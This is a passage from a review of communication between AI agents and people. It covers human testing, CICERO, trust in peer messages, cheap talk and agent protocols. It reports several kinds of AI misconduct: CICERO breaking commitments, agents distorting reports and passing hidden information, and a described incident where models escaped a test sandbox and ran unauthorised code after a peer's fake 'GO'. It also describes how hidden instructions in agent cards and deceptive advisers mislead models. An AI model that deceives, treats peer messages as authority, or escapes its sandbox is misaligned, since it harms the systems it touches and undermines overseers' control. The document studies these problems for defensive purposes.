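Even the best programs scored three or four points below trained neural networks when each played with its own kind. Chirra and colleagues suspected that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game reveals about the hidden cards, which a network can learn from billions of moves. They therefore combined the two. They trained a network by self-play and added a second loss for departing from the program's advice:

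$$L = L_{SP} + \lambda L_{CE}, \qquad L_{CE} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a_{\text{code}} \mid \tau)\right].$$

$L_{SP}$ is the usual self-play loss, $\tau$ is what the agent has observed and done so far, and $a_{\text{code}}$ is the move the program would make then. The second term is small when the network gives that move a high probability. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the network favors the program's conventions but can depart from them when another move yields clearly more reward. InstructRL used GPT-3.5's yes-or-no answers in much the same way, but a program can specify a move in every position.

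The hybrid built on GPT-6 Astra's program scored 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot and 21.75 with the bots trained on human games, the highest results with either. The same training method without a program to follow scored 4.41 and 11.64. The hybrid also scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot does with a copy of itself. With partners from other runs, the hybrid averaged 24.14, so it lost almost nothing in ordinary play.

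The researchers built hybrids only from programs whose authors had read the conventions, so the gain with the human-trained bots may come partly from pairing any sensible program with a network that plays well. Testing a hybrid based on a program whose author had not read the conventions would help separate that effect from the effect of the conventions.

Written conventions have so far clearly helped with a partner that follows them closely, but the evidence is much weaker for partners whose habits only partly match the text. In the Hanabi tests with H-group conventions, all of those partners were bots. Chirra and colleagues warn against taking their results as proof that such agents can work safely or well with people in the real world. Dizdarević and colleagues say their bots also still need testing in games with people.

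## Testing with people

Researchers have put people and agents together in kitchens, board games and picture-matching tasks, but few of them measured how much the talking contributed.

### What a sound test needs

Suppose a program plays the scout, who can see which corridor leads to the exit, people play the runner, and the pairs find the exit 90 per cent of the time. This could be because the scout's messages are clear, because the runners have learned its habits over many rounds, or because they have found some other way to tell the corridors apart.

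A sound test therefore uses people who are new to the agent and reports their first game separately, because zero-shot coordination concerns the first meeting. Some participants play with the channel switched off, and with an agent designed for silence, as Lowe and colleagues recommend for teams of machines. Pairs of people also play, both with and without the channel. If $T$ is a team's average score with talk and $S$ its score in silence, the benefit of talk is

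$$\Delta = T - S.$$

If $\Delta$ is 20 points for two people and 2 points for a person with the agent, talking helps in this task and the agent is bad at talking. If $\Delta$ is near zero for both, the task didn't need talk, and we learn little about the agent's language from the experiment.

Score, workload and liking need separate measures, because people can like a partner who doesn't help them or find a helpful one exhausting. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of people and machines that had to coordinate without speaking, used one questionnaire for workload and another for fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work. Its game advanced only when every player had chosen an action, so the agents gained nothing from being faster. A test of messages should instead let the game continue while people read, so that the results reflect the time reading takes.

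### Why stand-ins are weaker evidence

Language models stood in for people in the LangGround tests, but they do not talk the way people do. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), people described a layout bit by bit, while most of the models described all of it in their first message. Teams that included a person ended further from the target than teams of models, so tests with models alone would have overstated how well teams with people perform. The researchers also found it hard to get models to write instructions the way a person would.

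Bots trained on human games behave more like people, but those games had people on both sides. People behave differently when they believe a teammate is an AI. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) found this by passing off a human expert as an AI. A bot trained on games between people would miss this change. It also doesn't have to divide its attention between the task and the messages, and it can't report that the messages were annoying.

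### CICERO

The best-known talking agent tested against people is CICERO, which Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta published in 2022. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each running a European power, compete to capture territories called supply centres. Players negotiate in private, then all submit their moves at once. They need allies to get ahead, but only one can win, so alliances eventually break.

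CICERO combined a planner with a language model. The planner predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, then chose CICERO's own moves. The language model received these moves, along with moves for the player it was addressing, and wrote a message to fit them. Replies could change the planner's predictions, which could change its plan.

Both parts depended on games played by people. The language model learned from more than 40,000 games on webDiplomacy.net, and the planner stayed close to human play to avoid developing conventions that people wouldn't share.

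Over 40 games in an online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once. Its opponents did not know they were playing a program. The result shows that CICERO could compete with people in a game conducted in English, but not how much the English helped, because no version without messaging played in the league.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested this in 180 games between copies of CICERO. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were ordinary English, only the parts about moves, or random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the best type of message gained a copy 0.2 supply centres, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Talk made little difference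 here, but the copies share a planner, which people do not, and may already predict one another well.

The researchers also ran 24 games with 69 human players, who knew that some of their opponents were programs. A copy of CICERO won 20 of the games. Copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win.

To find out whether messages changed anyone's mind, the researchers compared the intended moves players entered before negotiating with their final orders. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the move and then made it. By this measure, CICERO persuaded people in 10.9 per cent of its attempts, about half the 21.1 per cent success rate when people tried to persuade one another. Some of those players may have changed their plans for reasons other than the messages.

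CICERO's honesty is disputed. Meta had tried to train it to be honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) collected cases in which it made a commitment it never intended to keep, attacked a player after agreeing not to, and pretended to have a girlfriend. These examples show that deception happened, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments, meaning moves a player agreed to and then did not make. These occurred in 0.76 per cent of CICERO's messages to people and 1.5 per cent of people's messages to one another.

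That count is rough, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it could not detect a false promise of a general alliance. It also counted honest changes of plan. CICERO may well have broken its word less often than people did, but people trusted it less. They marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. They also lied to it more, in about 5 per cent of their messages to it, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to people.

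### A kitchen where silent teams did best

Diplomacy players have several minutes to talk before they move. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested communication in a real-time task. A person and an agent based on GPT-4o mini made burgers in a version of Overcooked, in a narrow ring-shaped kitchen where they could easily block each other. Orders expired if the team was slow, and beef caught fire if it was left too long in the pan.

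The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups, in which both partners, only the person, only the agent, or neither could send messages. The agent wrote up to ten words at a time, and the person clicked one of 11 ready-made messages, such as a request for bread.

Each person played three games of 500 time steps with each of two agents. One agent modelled its partner. Every 75 time steps, it summarised the person's habits and likely plans from the game so far, and used the summary to adjust its actions and any messages. The other agent did not model its partner. Participants knew there were two kinds of agent but not how they differed. Of the 80 people recruited, 68 gave usable data, with 16 to 18 in each group.

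The table gives the average of each person's best score out of three games.

| Who could send messages | Agent without a partner model | Agent with a partner model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

With both agents, silent teams scored highest and teams with two-way messages scored lowest. Zhang and colleagues report that the effect of communication was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because individual scores varied widely. For either agent alone, the gap between silent and two-way teams is only about one and a half standard errors. Using the best of three games also leaves out the bad ones, so the result is weak evidence of how a first meeting would go.

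Most of the people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and said that sending them added to their workload. Most of those who could receive messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched the agent's actions instead. This was reasonable because both players could see the whole kitchen, so a message could reveal what the agent intended to do but nothing new about the kitchen. The result is therefore good evidence that messages can interfere with a fast task, but weak evidence about partners who see different things.

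The partner model had no significant effect on the score, but it made people agree more strongly that "the agent understands me", by about a third of a standard deviation. It also increased their sense of understanding the agent, by about half as much.

Participants' written comments help explain why feelings and scores differed. People felt understood when the agent did jobs that complemented theirs instead of repeating them. When they could send messages, they also noticed that the agent with the partner model followed their requests, and they found the game easier with it. A person can score just as well by working around a less considerate partner, but will notice the extra effort. The partner model also changed the division of work only slightly, raising the agent's share by about two percentage points.

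Testing with a rule-based partner instead of people would have given a different result. Before the experiment, the researchers paired each agent with such a partner for ten games, and the partner model raised the average score from 115.5 to 136. That gain may have been partly luck, since ten games is a small sample, but a rule-based partner also cannot make up for an agent's faults as people can.

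### Other comparisons with silence

In a virtual-reality study by Qin and colleagues, teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings. Each member saw only part of the view and controlled a different movement. Ten teams had three participants. In 12 others, two participants flew with an experimenter who knew the task well and whom they believed to be an AI. Every team played some rounds in silence, some with a fixed set of command words and some with free speech.

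People spoke less often and more briefly with the supposed AI, and their teams passed fewer rings than the all-human teams, even though the third member of the all-human teams was a beginner. Qin and colleagues suggest that reduced communication may have contributed to the lower scores. However, the all-human teams also scored higher in the silent rounds, and the form of communication did not significantly affect the score of either kind of team, so $\Delta$ was close to zero for both. A likelier cause is that the people paired with the supposed AI worked their controls more, perhaps to correct a partner they did not trust. The two kinds of team took part in separate phases of the study, so other differences between the groups may also matter.

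Talking helped in *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Shrutika and colleagues, 2024). Sixteen people made soup in Overcooked with four versions of an agent, on an easy, a medium and a hard map. The first version was silent, the second spoke only when asked for something, the third also offered a strategy about every 20 seconds, and the fourth gave instructions for every step. Each person played all 12 combinations of agent and map in random order, for 60 seconds each.

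The talking agents outscored the silent one on almost every map, but the best amount of talk varied by map. On the easy map, the agent that waited to be asked did best, with an average of 83.6 points. On the medium map, the agent that gave constant instructions outscored it. On the hard map, occasional suggestions worked better than constant instructions, which were often poor and took effort to assess.

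These scores are coarse. A correct soup was worth 53 points, so one more soup from half the participants would raise an average by about 26. The participants had also practised with all four agents. The game paused during strategy discussions, so part of the time spent talking did not count against the team.

People's preferences did not follow the scores. More than half preferred the silent agent on the easy map, where it scored lowest. On one map, the agent that gave constant instructions scored almost twice as high as the one that waited to be asked, but nobody preferred it and 56 per cent preferred the one that waited. Preferences did not match ratings of trust and intelligence either, which rose steadily the more an agent talked.

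Other recent trials that include a condition without communication tend to test people and agents separately. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared groups of people with groups of language-model agents, each with and without communication. Communication helped both, but it helped people less because they already coordinated well without it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which concerns people and a language model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, describes communication as "almost entirely untested" in strategic games of this kind.

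### How two people come to say less

Partners need fewer words as they get used to each other. Psychologists study this with repeated reference games, in which a director describes one of several odd shapes and a matcher has to find it. As the same shapes recur, a director might go from a long description of a figure's head, arms and legs to just "leaping dancer".

The short name works because both partners know that an earlier description led the matcher to the right shape, and the name only has to remind them of it. Either partner can supply the words. In one pair, the matcher helped to coin "scary rodent" for a basket, and both were using it by the third round. Such a name is a convention between the two partners, so a newcomer might not know which basket it meant.

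Some of the shortening could come from practice at the game rather than from forming names for particular shapes. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) separated these effects by having five shapes come up in every block and five others only once. Pairs of people sped up more on the repeated shapes, as expected if they were forming names for them.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5 over 50 rounds with ten shapes. The partners took turns as director, and both learned after each round whether the matcher had been right. The matcher could not ask questions. The researchers did not tell the 109 participants whether their partner was a person. Each block in the table covers all ten shapes once.

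| Pair | Correct, first block | Correct, last block | Words, first block | Words, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between 20 and 58 | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |

Two copies of GPT-5 became almost perfect at the task, but their descriptions stayed long. Nothing rewarded them for using fewer words, and they had access to every earlier description. The mixed pairs improved but remained well behind the other two kinds of pair.

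People mostly compared the shapes to familiar things, while GPT-5 often listed triangles and angles. When describing shapes to a person, GPT-5 was also no more likely to reuse wording that had worked than wording that had failed. In a second experiment, the researchers told it to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. It then wrote about as briefly as people do and began to reuse wording that had worked. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed far below that of two people, even though 59 per cent of GPT-5's partners took it for a person by the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need to see the shapes in similar ways.

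Letting the partners chat freely did not solve the problem. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs arrange 12 baskets in order four times, exchanging as many messages as they liked. The 103 participants formed 32 human pairs and 39 pairs of one person and GPT-5.2.

The human pairs' accuracy rose from 80 per cent to more than 90 while they used fewer words. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 percentage points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, the pair started with the lowest accuracy, did not improve, and needed by far the most words and turns. People rated their human partners between 4.25 and 4.88 out of 5 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability, and GPT-5.2 below 3.

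GPT-5.2 often confirmed a basket by repeating the director's whole description and then picked the wrong one. As with "row 1" in the maze, repeating the words did not show that it had understood them. People usually confirmed with just "got it".

Some of the decline came from GPT-5.2 losing track of the task, not from a failure to build conventions. As director, it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. The researchers had also turned off its extended reasoning to keep replies quick. Turning reasoning on mostly kept accuracy above 90 per cent in a few later games, but these were between two copies of the model, without people. Both studies used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

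Training can teach a model to shorten its descriptions. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a speaker model write four descriptions of each target picture for a listener model. They then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked over any that were longer or failed, without using records of people playing repeated games.

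The trained speaker then played with human listeners, who chose among four pictures. With photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter over a game while success rose by about 15 per cent. With abstract shapes, the messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. People also responded faster to its descriptions than to those of models that did not adapt. Rewarding success alone gave higher accuracy, but the messages grew longer. Rewarding brevity alone led to more mistakes.

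This is good evidence that an agent can learn to build conventions that people follow. But the people only listened and clicked. They could not suggest a name of their own, as the matcher did with "scary rodent", so the experiment did not test whether the agent could adopt a person's suggestion.

### What people have tested

An agent can be easy to understand without understanding its partner, and the two can understand each other without scoring higher. The table lists these results separately.

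| Study | Did people understand the agent? | Did the agent understand people? | Did talk raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | They took up 11% of its new suggestions | It took up 9% of theirs | Hardly, but tested only between copies of CICERO |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | No, silent teams scored highest |
| Liu and colleagues | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Usually, with the game stopped for discussions |
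| Qin and colleagues | No real AI took part | No real AI took part | No clear difference |
| Jones and colleagues | Less well than they understood people | Less well than people did | Yes, since guessing would score 10% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Well at first, then much worse | Poorly throughout | Yes, since few baskets would match by chance |
| Vaduguru and colleagues | Yes, and better over time | Not tested | Yes, since guessing would score 25% |

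Talking clearly helps in reference games, because the matcher relies entirely on the description. A benefit is much harder to show in tasks where partners also act and can watch each other. The table omits InstructRL's human test because the players could not talk during the game.

None of these experiments tested a person and a real agent on a timed task, both with and without messages, when each had information the other lacked. The spacecraft study came closest. A follow-up would fill this gap if it replaced the hidden expert with a working agent and used a task in which all-human teams clearly score higher when they can talk.

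### The cost of a message

A message takes time to write and read, and attention away from the task. Suppose it takes $c$ seconds of a partner's time and has a probability $q$ of preventing a mistake that would waste $w$ seconds. It saves time on average only if

$$qw > c.$$

If an agent's note that it is making the lettuce burger takes two seconds to read, and a duplicate burger wastes 20 seconds, the note is worthwhile only when the person would otherwise have made the duplicate more than 10% of the time. That chance may be lower in a kitchen where both cooks can see everything. Without a message, a runner who cannot see the exit would pick the wrong corridor half the time, so a short message is almost certainly worth reading.

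The controls affect $c$ too. Zhang and colleagues' participants moved with the keyboard but had to reach for the mouse to send a message. Speaking aloud would leave their hands free, though it would still take attention. Short names reduce $c$ for both partners.

Talk can also commit a team to a slow plan. *TextCraft* (2026) matched silent teams of language models against teams of the same models that could chat, in a strategy game where each player saw only its own observations. One weaker model announced 25 times that its barracks was ready, and 21 of those announcements were false. The stronger team agreed on a plan to expand slowly, which left it behind the silent team. Without that plan it kept pace, and the two allies attacked the same target in 30 per cent of their kills, compared with 4 per cent for the silent team.

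The agent's own delay can also hurt performance. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), small language models responded quickly in the burger kitchen but chose poor actions, and reasoning models took so long that orders expired. A simple rule-based program outperformed all of them. The researchers therefore let such a program act while a language model infers what the partner is trying to do and revises the rules. In tests with people, this agent outperformed other language-model agents in both score and ratings, but the tests did not compare working with and without communication.

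The small agents that Srikanth and colleagues trained avoid this delay. Messages helped them in two simulated tasks that depend on hidden information. In the first, the agent landed a spacecraft near danger zones that only the sender could see, and messages raised its average score from −7.40 to −3.36. In the second, it drove on a road where other vehicles were about to merge, and messages raised the score from 13.98 to 18.17.

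No people took part. A scripted program sent every message, and its information was always correct. A person warning a driver about a merging car may speak too late, leave out which side the car is coming from, or be wrong.

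## Deciding whether to believe another agent's message

The driving agent in that last experiment could safely act on every warning because the program sending them was always right and had nothing to gain by lying. An agent that meets a stranger can't assume either of these things. If the stranger reports that the bridge ahead is unsafe, it may have misread a sensor, or it may be lying to keep the bridge for itself. Someone else may also have sent the message under the stranger's name.

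Each possibility calls for a different check. The receiver can catch a mistake by consulting a second source or looking at the bridge. To judge a motive, the receiver has to work out what the sender gains by being believed. Credentials can establish who sent the message, but a properly identified sender can still be wrong or dishonest. If the words have shifted in meaning, none of these checks helps, and the receiver needs the tests described earlier.

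### When the sender may be mistaken

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.3, meaning the receiver thinks it 30 per cent likely before hearing from anyone. A peer that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, reports that it is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 0.63.$$

If a second, equally reliable peer agrees and makes its errors independently, the factors of 0.8 and 0.2 are squared and the probability rises to 0.87. If the second peer is a copy of the first and repeats all its errors, it was certain to agree, so its report adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.63. If it copies the first peer half the time and otherwise judges independently, the probability rises to 0.72.

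The difference can change what the receiver should do. In Cat and Dog, for example, acting on a true belief earns 10, acting on a false one loses 10, and looking first always earns 5.

| Reports that the claim is true | Probability | Average payoff from acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.63 | 2.6 | Look first |
| Two, independent | 0.87 | 7.5 | Act |
| Two, from copies with the same errors | 0.63 | 2.6 | Look first |

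A receiver that mistakes the copies for independent witnesses will act at once, expecting 7.5 and getting 2.6 on average.

Different language models are not fully independent sources either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97 per cent of such cases on one set of questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, matched in more than 99 per cent. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so choosing two good models from different companies does not guarantee independent answers.

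Voting is less reliable when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

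Letting the models talk before they vote can make them even less independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and reconsider over several rounds. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common, depending on the model, than when the copies reconsidered just as often without seeing the others' answers. By the researchers' measure, three copies that kept debating were worth little more than one independent opinion. Debate was only about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote in two of the three models, and the gain in the third was too small to be sure of. A receiver that wants several opinions should therefore collect them before the peers read each other's.

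### How readily models believe a peer

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on deliberate deception. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, which knew the right answer, sent them suggestions under secret instructions to either help or mislead them.

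Without advice, the models' average success rates were between 67 and 74 per cent across the three kinds of task. Helpful advice raised success by an average of 19.9 percentage points, and misleading advice lowered it by 40.6. Models that did well without advice did not reliably resist misleading advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the coding tasks. Figures for individual models are rough, because there were only four website tasks and ten of each other kind. An adviser that has the correct answer and invents arguments against it is also a harder test than a peer that has made an unintentional mistake.

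The researchers then asked the models to rate each suggested action from −1 to 1 before taking it. On average, every model rated the harmful suggestions below zero and the helpful ones above zero. So the models could often identify bad advice, but did not use that judgement when they acted.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) studied plain errors, using four older open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw bare answers from six simulated peers, and answered again. When the peers were split, models abandoned a correct answer 15.6 per cent of the time. When all six gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 62.9 per cent. When all six were correct, the effect was smaller, with the share of wrong answers that models corrected rising from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

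Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but the comparison is uneven. In the split groups, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer was already ahead. Moving to six correct peers was therefore a smaller change than moving to six wrong ones. As the researchers point out, the questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder. Models clearly can be misled, but how often varied widely, from Gemma-2-9B, which abandoned 18.4 per cent of its correct answers, to Qwen2.5-7B, which abandoned 95.5 per cent.

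Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found much less conformity in a similar experiment, reported in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers, and the models adopted it in 13.3 per cent of trials. Qu and colleagues used different models, questions and prompts, so neither figure shows how often models in general adopt wrong answers from their peers.

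Soffer and colleagues mainly studied how the peers' identity affected conformity. Conformity rose to 16.7 per cent when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. This happened both with real groups, such as the model's family, and with meaningless assignments to "Blue" or "Green". One correct peer did not reliably reduce conformity. When that peer came from the other group, models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, in 21.4 per cent of trials. In a team of agents from several companies, a correct warning might therefore be ignored because it came from another company's agent.

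Asking models to reason step by step cut conformity in the basic condition to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the group effects. But in Qu and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong, and asking models to reflect made them less likely to change their answers, even when a change would have helped.

Agents can mislead one another without exchanging any sentences. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models choose and recommend songs from a list of 48, judging by titles and lyrics. Thousands of copies of each model did this in turn, and some could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing the counts shifted their choices away from those of copies that judged alone. When songs were listed by popularity, this effect was about four times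 as strong as in an earlier experiment with people, though the comparison is rough because those people could hear the music. With that ordering, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did, in all 13 models.

This is the problem of the two copies on a larger scale. Most of the agents behind two hundred recommendations had seen the count before adding to it, so the recommendations are not two hundred independent opinions. Reasoning models and more capable models were less susceptible to this influence, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were listed by popularity. Robinson and colleagues' results suggest that greater capability is still not enough when someone is trying to deceive.

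### When the sender wants something else

Crewmates and imposters both made things up in Among Us, and researchers dispute how honest CICERO was. A receiver can often guess that a sender has its own aims, but it still has to decide how much of the message to believe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, gives the standard analysis of this problem.

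Suppose an agent asks a scheduler for computing time. Its true need, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows it. The scheduler chooses an amount $y$ and wants to match the need, so its loss is $(y-\theta)^2$. The agent wants a little more than it needs, so its loss is $(y-\theta-b)^2$, where $b$ is its bias. Messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect either loss and the scheduler can't check them.

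Agents in this setting will not keep reporting their exact needs. If the scheduler took each report as exact and $b$ were 0.05, an agent that needed 0.40 would ask for 0.45. If the scheduler expected this and subtracted 0.05, the agent would gain by asking for even more.

Vaguer messages can work. The agent says only which part of the range its need falls in, and the scheduler gives the midpoint of that part. For the agent to have no reason to lie, an agent exactly on a boundary must be equally happy with the amounts on either side. That condition makes each part $4b$ wider than the one below, so $N$ parts fit between 0 and 1 only if

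$$2N(N-1)b < 1.$$

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three parts and 1.2 for four. At most three messages can therefore have different effects, and the boundaries between the three parts are at 0.133 and 0.467.

| Message | True need | Amount given |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Medium" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "High" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

An agent that needs exactly 0.133 would like 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300. The highest part of the range is the widest because a biased agent is tempted to exaggerate its need, so a claim of high need must be the least precise.

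These three words still reduce the scheduler's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. The reduction shrinks as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even a division into two parts is impossible, so the scheduler can learn nothing from any message.

Shared interests make honest talk possible but do not ensure it. There is always an equilibrium in which messages carry no information, even when $b$ is 0 and the two sides want exactly the same thing. Alice and Bob were in such an equilibrium when her light signals were random and he ignored them.

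The result covers a single exchange in which both sides know the bias and respond to each other as well as possible. If they expect to meet again, exaggerating now can make the agent less credible later. Checkable claims and penalties for false ones also give the agent reason to report accurately, and its messages are then no longer cheap talk. A model trained to be honest may state its exact need even when exaggerating would benefit it. However, the experiments on credulity show that many models don't discount a doubtful message nearly as much as the theory assumes, so a dishonest sender can mislead them more than it could mislead Crawford and Sobel's scheduler.

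Instructions to behave well are not a dependable substitute for penalties. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of language-model agents with competing incentives. In one scenario, an agent with private information could raise its own payoff by leaving out, distorting or inventing details in its report to the others. Across scenarios of this kind, warnings and requests to act fairly often failed to prevent exploitation when agents benefited from it and nothing in the environment stopped them. Agents may also convey information to one another that does not appear in the readable text, so a person who reads every message could still miss part of the exchange.

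### A report is not a command

Robinson and colleagues recount a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's internal models got out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models coordinated through an improvised message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without permission. Another then posted "GO" and an artificial six-minute deadline. The first agent concluded, "Wow crucial: the GO authorization arrived!", and ran the unauthorised code.

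A receiver should treat a peer's message as a report, to be weighed along with everything else it knows. "The manager has approved this" may raise the probability of approval, perhaps to 0.63, but permission has to come from someone entitled to grant it, through a channel the receiver can check. Being accurate doesn't give a peer that authority, so an agent that is always right about bridges still can't order one closed. Similarly, "GO" would not have been an authorisation even if the receiver had known exactly who wrote it, because the other agent had no permission to give.

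A title in the text of a message is not a good reason to believe the sender, because anyone can type one. Titles can still sway models. When Qu and colleagues put a label such as "team leader" beside one simulated peer's name, models facing a split group abandoned correct answers 20.6 per cent of the time, up from 15.6 per cent.

### What agent protocols verify

Agents from different organisations increasingly exchange tasks through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes its growing use in business. Version 1.0.0 came out in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its address, skills and the kinds of credentials it accepts. The table summarises the rules in the *Agent2Agent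 (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

| Question for the receiver | What A2A 1.0 provides |
|---|---|
| Is this the right server? | Encryption is mandatory in production, and clients should check the server's certificate |
| Who is making this request? | The server must authenticate every request |
| Has anyone altered the Agent Card? | Signatures are optional, and clients should verify one before trusting a card |
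| May this caller do this? | The server must check, but each agent sets its own rules |
| What does an approval cover, and for how long? | Not defined |
| Is the message true? | Not covered |

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a signature on an agent's card shows nobody has altered the card, but the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the signing key. Unsigned cards are riskier because an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, or hide instructions to the reader's model in the description of a skill. The signature also doesn't cover the messages that follow. If an authenticated agent passes on a claim from a third agent, the receiver has verified only the agent that passed it on.

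In A2A, an agent can pause a task and request authorisation, and other agents can pass the request up a chain until it reaches a person. AGNTCY notes that the pause itself does not authorise anything, and that an approval given during it does not automatically extend to later messages about the same task. The protocol also has no standard field for the operation a caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from ordinary text. This makes a rule such as "this caller may never restart a server" harder to enforce.

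AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out these gaps because it is developing an identity system to fill some of them, but the specification supports its main points. Its system gives agents a verifiable badge that shows who published them. AGNTCY says that deciding whether to trust the issuer is a separate matter here too.

Strangers pose a further problem, because many systems accept only callers that have registered in advance. The Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to reach software tools, revised its authorisation rules in July 2026. According to AGNTCY, the protocol now recommends that an unregistered program identify itself by a web address where its details and public keys can be found. The other side can then confirm who controls the address, but not how reliable or honest that party is.

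### Checks a receiver can make

A receiver can ask for evidence it can inspect, such as a photograph of the bridge or a test result it can reproduce. An explanation is not a substitute, because a mistaken or dishonest peer can supply one too. Yet Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning influenced models more than its bare answer did. The models also did not always reason about the explanation before changing their answers. When the researchers interrupted Qwen3.5-9B after it had read its peers' messages but before it wrote any reasoning of its own, 65.4 per cent of its eventual changes of answer were already in place, compared with 22.3 per cent when it reconsidered alone. Inspecting evidence takes time, and a sender may have good reasons not to share a private record.

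Comparing the claim with one's own observations often takes less effort. In the earlier example, suppose the receiver has a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time and indicates that the claim is false. If the sensor's errors are independent of the peer's, the probability that the claim is true drops from 0.63 to 0.16, and the receiver can act as though it were false without looking further.

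Robinson and colleagues built such a check, called a vigilance harness. The agent estimates how useful each suggested action would be, and a program uses these estimates to update a running judgement of the adviser. The program then weighs that judgement against the agent's own ability to decide whether the agent should follow the advice. Under misleading advice, the harness helped agents recover the success rates they had without an adviser, and it kept most of the benefit of helpful advice. It requires an extra judgement from the model at each decision. It also depends on the agent's ability to tell good advice from bad, so it would help least when only the sender can see what matters and the receiver therefore most needs the message.

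A track record can help there, provided the receiver eventually learns which reports were true. If a peer has been right in $k$ of $n$ checked reports, a simple estimate of its reliability is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

When a stranger has no record, the receiver estimates a probability of 0.5 that the stranger's report is correct. If the receiver already gave a claim a probability of 0.3, a report from the stranger that it is true leaves that probability unchanged. After eight of the stranger's ten reports have proved correct, the estimate is 0.75, and a new report raises the probability of the claim from 0.3 to 0.56. The receiver has to check all ten reports to get this estimate.

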